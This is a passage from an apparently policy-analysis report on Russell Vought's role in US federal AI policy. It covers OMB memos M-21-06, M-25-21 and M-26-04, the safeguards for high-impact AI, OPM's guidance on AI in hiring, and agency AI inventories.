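Agencies had to submit those plans by May 17, 2021, and post them online. By then Vought had left office and President Biden's appointees were running OMB. Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for the plans in late 2022 for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They found that around 88 percent of the 41 agencies likely to be covered had not filed one, so only about five had complied. Some others may have sent OIRA a plan without posting it, which would also have broken the rules.

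At least one agency's reply to the memo was of little use. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) states that the department "has no information in response." The department oversees laboratories that do a great deal of AI research, but it may not have been regulating any company's AI.

Lawrence and colleagues attributed the poor results to vague instructions about who had to comply and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership. The change of president probably mattered too. A later study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 86 percent of large agencies had submitted the plans or statements required by the Biden administration's 2024 memo on government AI. The comparison is rough because that memo covered different agencies and a different subject, but it suggests that agencies can file AI paperwork while the administration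 that requested it is still in office.

M-21-06 may have affected agencies' thinking, but it had few publicly visible effects in its first two years. An OMB memo depends on someone at OMB following up on it, which is consistent with Vought's view of how the bureaucracy behaves.

### The search for rules to repeal

Vought returned to OMB in February 2025. In April he signed M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which covers the government's own use of AI. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memo. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, M-25-21 does not govern agencies' regulatory actions on "non-agency uses of AI" (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). The 2020 memo, M-21-06, therefore still has a separate role in guiding those actions.

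M-21-06 also fits other regulatory policy better now than it did under Biden, who revoked Executive Order 13771 on his first day. Under the 10-for-1 order, agencies again get credit for deregulatory actions. The order also restored the 2003 cost-benefit manual that M-21-06 directs agencies to use.

The next big step came from other officials. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, carries the names of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Vought did not sign it, but it gives OMB two deregulatory tasks:

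- OMB leads work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment." The plan says that this should be consistent with Executive Order 14192, the 10-for-1 order.
- OMB works with agencies that have discretionary funding for AI to ensure that they consider a state's AI regulations when they award money. They should limit funding if those regulations may make it less effective, so far as the law allows.

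The plan does not define "unnecessarily." An agency could define it using the tests in M-21-06, and would then keep a rule whose benefits justified its costs. But an agency short of credits under the 10-for-1 rule would have a reason to call a useful rule unnecessary.

The plan directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. The office published its request in September 2025 and took comments for about a month. Companies know best which rules get in their way, but they have little reason to point out what those rules prevent. The plan did not set a deadline for OMB's repeals or require OMB to publish a list of them, so it is hard to trace a particular repeal to the request. The Labor Department's withdrawal of its bulletin on AI and wage law was the kind of action the plan called for, whether or not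 the plan prompted it.

The plan also called for reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation." This fits Vought's belief that independent agencies should follow the president's policy. But the plan did not assign the review to OMB, and Kratsios and Sacks had their own reasons to want it.

Besides deregulation, the plan covers AI's risks. The White House accepted that experts often cannot explain why an advanced model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for research on understanding and controlling such models, and said regulators should explore using tests of AI systems when they apply existing law. It gave the research mainly to the Defense Department's research agency, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, while OMB got the job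 of removing rules.

### Vought at the consumer bureau

As acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Vought has also been a regulator. Lenders increasingly use complex algorithms to decide who gets credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the bureau's Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the bureau issued a circular explaining that this applies even if the algorithm is too complicated for the lender to understand, which in effect bars lenders from using models whose credit decisions they cannot explain.

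In May 2025, under Vought, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on a wide range of subjects. Withdrawing guidance removes an agency's explanation of the law but does not change the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the 2022 circular. Applicants can also sue lenders that break the Act.

But rejected applicants rarely know enough about a lender's model to bring a case, and Vought had frozen the bureau's own cases. This weakens one of the better arguments in M-21-06, that an agency can reasonably decline to write a new AI rule because existing law already covers the problem. That argument holds only if someone enforces the law, and Vought was cutting back on both guidance and enforcement at the bureau.

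### State laws and the turn toward security

The White House's list of AI orders, in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, shows that the administration's attention has moved to state laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order on a national policy framework for AI that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. M-21-06 had already suggested that agencies use their authority against burdensome state laws that stood in the way of a national market, but suing the states was much more aggressive.

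The order also told agencies to consider, in consultation with Sacks, whether to make their discretionary grants conditional on states' AI laws. The July plan had given OMB the lead on a similar task. OMB can still influence grants through its control of agencies' budgets, but the policy was at least as much Trump's and Sacks's as Vought's.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which introduced a voluntary review of advanced models. This fits the preference in M-21-06 for voluntary arrangements over rules. The review would also probably need no offsets under the 10-for-1 rule, since companies can avoid the cost by not taking part. Neither point is evidence that Vought designed the review, because many people in the administration and the industry prefer voluntary measures for their own reasons.

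In September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence," and an accord with AI companies, Nextgov reported. On October 4 Trump announced a task force on the subject and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House now sees the most advanced AI largely as a security problem, whereas M-21-06 treated security as one consideration among many.

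OMB would become much more important if an agency tried to make model reviews mandatory, because OIRA would then help decide whether the rule qualified for the national security exemption from the 10-for-1 order.

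## Rules for the government's own use of AI

OMB has more direct power over the AI that agencies use than over the AI that companies sell to the public. In memo M-25-21, signed on April 3, 2025, Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" on it. He also kept most of the safeguards from the memo it replaced, the Biden administration's M-24-10 of March 2024.

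### The legal basis

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, the Biden administration's memo on agencies' use of AI. Vought could not simply have withdrawn the memo, because Congress had told OMB to give agencies guidance on AI in both the AI in Government Act (2020) and the Advancing American AI Act (2022). But he probably could have cut more than he did. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the explicit demand for minimum safeguards to a 2023 order by Biden, which Trump had already revoked. Friedler worked on M-24-10.

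The 10-for-1 order did not affect M-25-21, because OMB does not count internal guidance to agencies under that order. Vought did not have to offset the new memo, and he earned no credit for making it about a third shorter than the old one. Any influence his philosophy had is in the memo's emphasis and design.

OMB's AI memos may owe a lot to Vought's staff. The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, a part of OMB, led the work on them, according to Friedler and Selbst. In a 2025 White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of that office blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

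### The push for adoption

M-25-21 requires agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation and responsible adoption. The largest agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for doing so. With some exceptions, agencies must also share their custom-built AI code with each other. They should buy American AI where they can.

Each agency must have a chief AI officer, a position the Biden administration had already required. Vought recast these officers as advocates who "champion" their agency's AI goals and promote adoption. They also oversee the safeguards and can waive them, which gives them a conflict of interest. This conflict existed to some extent under the Biden administration, whose memo M-24-10 also promoted innovation. At large agencies, a board chaired at the deputy secretary level, with members from the privacy and civil rights offices, can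 check the chief AI officer.

### Which uses are high-impact

Most government AI, such as a tool that summarizes meetings, needs no special safeguards under the memo. The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. That includes effects on their access to jobs, credit and government services. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

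Vought's memo lists 15 categories of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include AI for medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, benefits fraud detection and job applicant screening. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reconsider that determination at any time. Having a person approve each decision does not automatically exempt the AI.

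M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards to their other AI either, though OMB encourages them to. Some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI therefore fall under separate policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### The minimum risk management practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

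1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can query it and check the answers.
2. Assess its impact, including its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
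3. Monitor the AI after deployment for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of civil rights law.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

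Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, and only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

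Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of every waiver and every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. They must also post a compliance plan every two years until 2036. They had until April 3, 2026, to put the required risk management practices in place for high-impact uses, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

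### Continuity with the Biden memo

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Vought, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, which covers mostly the same uses |
| Presumed categories | Include election systems and many uses in education | Omit both |
| Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and appeals | Required | Required |
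| Notifying people whom an AI decision harms | Required | Not required |
| Letting people opt out of AI decisions | Required | Not required |
| Discrimination | A separate duty to monitor for it and reduce it | Part of general monitoring and impact assessments |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| AI that does not comply | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) concluded that OMB had reinforced Biden's system instead of dismantling it. Friedler and Selbst were also struck by how much of it survived. They are right about the structure, because the language about bureaucracy does not suspend any of the seven practices, and agencies still have to shut down AI that fails to meet them.

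A person can still appeal a decision made with AI, but the agency no longer has to notify people harmed by such a decision. Someone who doesn't know AI was involved is unlikely to challenge its output. Other laws may require the agency to explain its decision, but not necessarily to mention the AI.

M-24-10 already used the phrase "principal basis." But the Biden administration also asked agencies to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Under Vought's memo, even the list of presumed uses covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision. The main argument for an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards is therefore that its AI is not a principal basis for a decision.

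### AI in federal hiring

In August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that four common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists them as drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before an offer and analyzing completed hiring.

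Evaluating applicants is the contentious use, because M-25-21 presumes that AI for screening them is high-impact. OPM reasoned that an AI summary is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the application and decides on that basis. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, it is a principal basis and the agency must apply the safeguards. OPM took a similar view of AI that scores and ranks candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers.

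Suppose 500 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or about 83 hours in all. If an AI highlights the relevant lines, the official might need six minutes each, or 50 hours, and the AI is probably not high-impact. If the official reads only the 100 applications that the AI recommends, the work takes 10 hours, but the AI is high-impact because it has in effect rejected the other 400 people. Relying too much on the AI therefore saves the official 73 hours, compared with 33 hours for using it as OPM intends.

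OPM's chief information officer argued that agencies had been "overly cautious." Starr wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Delay hurts applicants, who may take another job while they wait. Starr also wrote that employees who try AI risk being blamed for misusing it, while others enjoy the benefits.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. He told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, that an AI's summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets hired, yet the agency may not have to test the tool first. He pointed out that calling a tool high-impact does not ban it.

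OPM's reading fits the text of M-25-21, which allows for AI that contributes to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, but it is harder to apply. An official who reads the AI's summary first may believe he has reached his own conclusion when he has mostly accepted the AI's. OPM tells agencies to check samples of the AI's work and record the official's reasons, which would catch some of these cases. OPM's memo is only advice. OPM consulted OMB, but each agency makes its own decision, and M-25-21 prevails if the two memos conflict.

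### Inventories and compliance

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up 105 percent from 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings put the increase at 69 percent. The figures probably differ because the 2024 total was 1,757 in an early count and roughly 2,130 after more agencies had reported. Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

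Agencies rated 445 AI uses as high-impact, or 12.3 percent of the total. In 2024 they had rated 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5 percent. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 stayed in the riskier category and 32 dropped out, so most remained subject to the safeguards. The 32 include nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses moved into the riskier category.

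Across the whole inventory, agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not. In interviews with FedScoop, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the test "extremely narrow," and Friedler said it would be much easier to ask whether an AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would apply the full safeguards to tools with very little influence.

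Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested an AI without reporting it, so this does not mean that 85 percent were unsafe. Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. There appears to be no public count of the uses that met the deadline or of those that agencies shut down.

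OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers, but a governmentwide total does not appear to be public. Under the Biden memo, OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Vought in effect gave every agency an extra 16 months.

An audit of the Small Business Administration shows how the system can fail. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency had also omitted from its inventory a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Agency managers said the pilot was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

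The inspector general has the better argument, because M-25-21 lists both loan applications and fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers could still have a case if investigators checked every flagged loan themselves, or if the chief AI officer had certified the pilot as exempt. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations and said it was "actively working" on its AI governance.

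### Staff cuts and human oversight

The safeguards depend on staff to test AI, review assessments and hear appeals, but the administration has cut the federal workforce. Brookings counted only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly require AI expertise. Many of the AI specialists hired under Biden were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to fire, but it is unclear how many left.

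Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, said at a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring of the department's networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favored keeping humans involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

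M-25-21 does not require a person to approve every action, so Rojas's approach may be acceptable for low-risk work but would be much harder to defend for a high-impact use. A shortage of reviewers also undermines OPM's argument about hiring, which depends on officials having time to read the applications themselves.

The administration says AI relieves the staff shortage. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said AI can free employees to concentrate on questions that need humans, according to FedScoop. The administration has also created the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. Both could help, but an agency needs experienced staff to check the AI before relying on the time saved is safe. Vought's support for a smaller workforce that is easier to fire may therefore have weakened the safeguards more than anything he cut from M-24-10.

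### Buying AI

Agencies get much of their AI from contractors. OMB issued a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. It applies to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025. Contracts must ensure that vendors' products comply with the safeguards for high-impact AI. Vendors may not train commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should also protect their rights to data and AI outputs, avoid depending on a single vendor, and favor American products.

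Brookings again found more continuity than change, although it described the restriction on training as new. It cautioned that OMB's memos bind agencies, not companies, so the terms matter only if agencies write them into contracts.

### "Unbiased AI" and presidential control

Vought added political conditions on December 11, 2025, when he signed M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Trump had ordered the guidance that July in an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy:

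- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be nonpartisan, and its developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for more, such as the model's built-in instructions, the results of tests for political bias, or any changes the vendor made to comply with state or foreign rules. Because the bias tests are among these optional requests, the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* slightly overstated the memo's requirements when it described the memo as directing vendors to measure political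 bias.

New contracts must include these terms, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

The paperwork is fairly light because most large developers already publish the basic documents, and Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a vendor can choose tests that its model passes. But outside testing would not settle what counts as neutral on a disputed question, and officials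 who answer to the president will often decide that.

Under M-26-04, a vendor can lose a contract over a model's political slant without anyone showing that it caused harm. This departs from the light-touch policy of M-21-06, Vought's 2020 guidance on companies' AI, in which he wanted agencies to show evidence of a specific risk before they imposed a rule. The usual defense is that the government is acting as a customer and can specify what it wants. Companies that dislike the terms can sell elsewhere, though a developer may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a federal version.

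The memo fits Vought's commitment to presidential control much better. In his 2023 chapter, he had proposed using contracts against "woke" corporate policies. But Trump's order required the guidance, so Vought's signature is only modest evidence of his influence. FedScoop reported that Ueland has suggested using AI to read policy documents to make sure that agencies follow "presidential direction and presidential intent." The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, already uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs. Whether M-25-21's safeguards apply to such tools may again depend on whether officials read the documents themselves.
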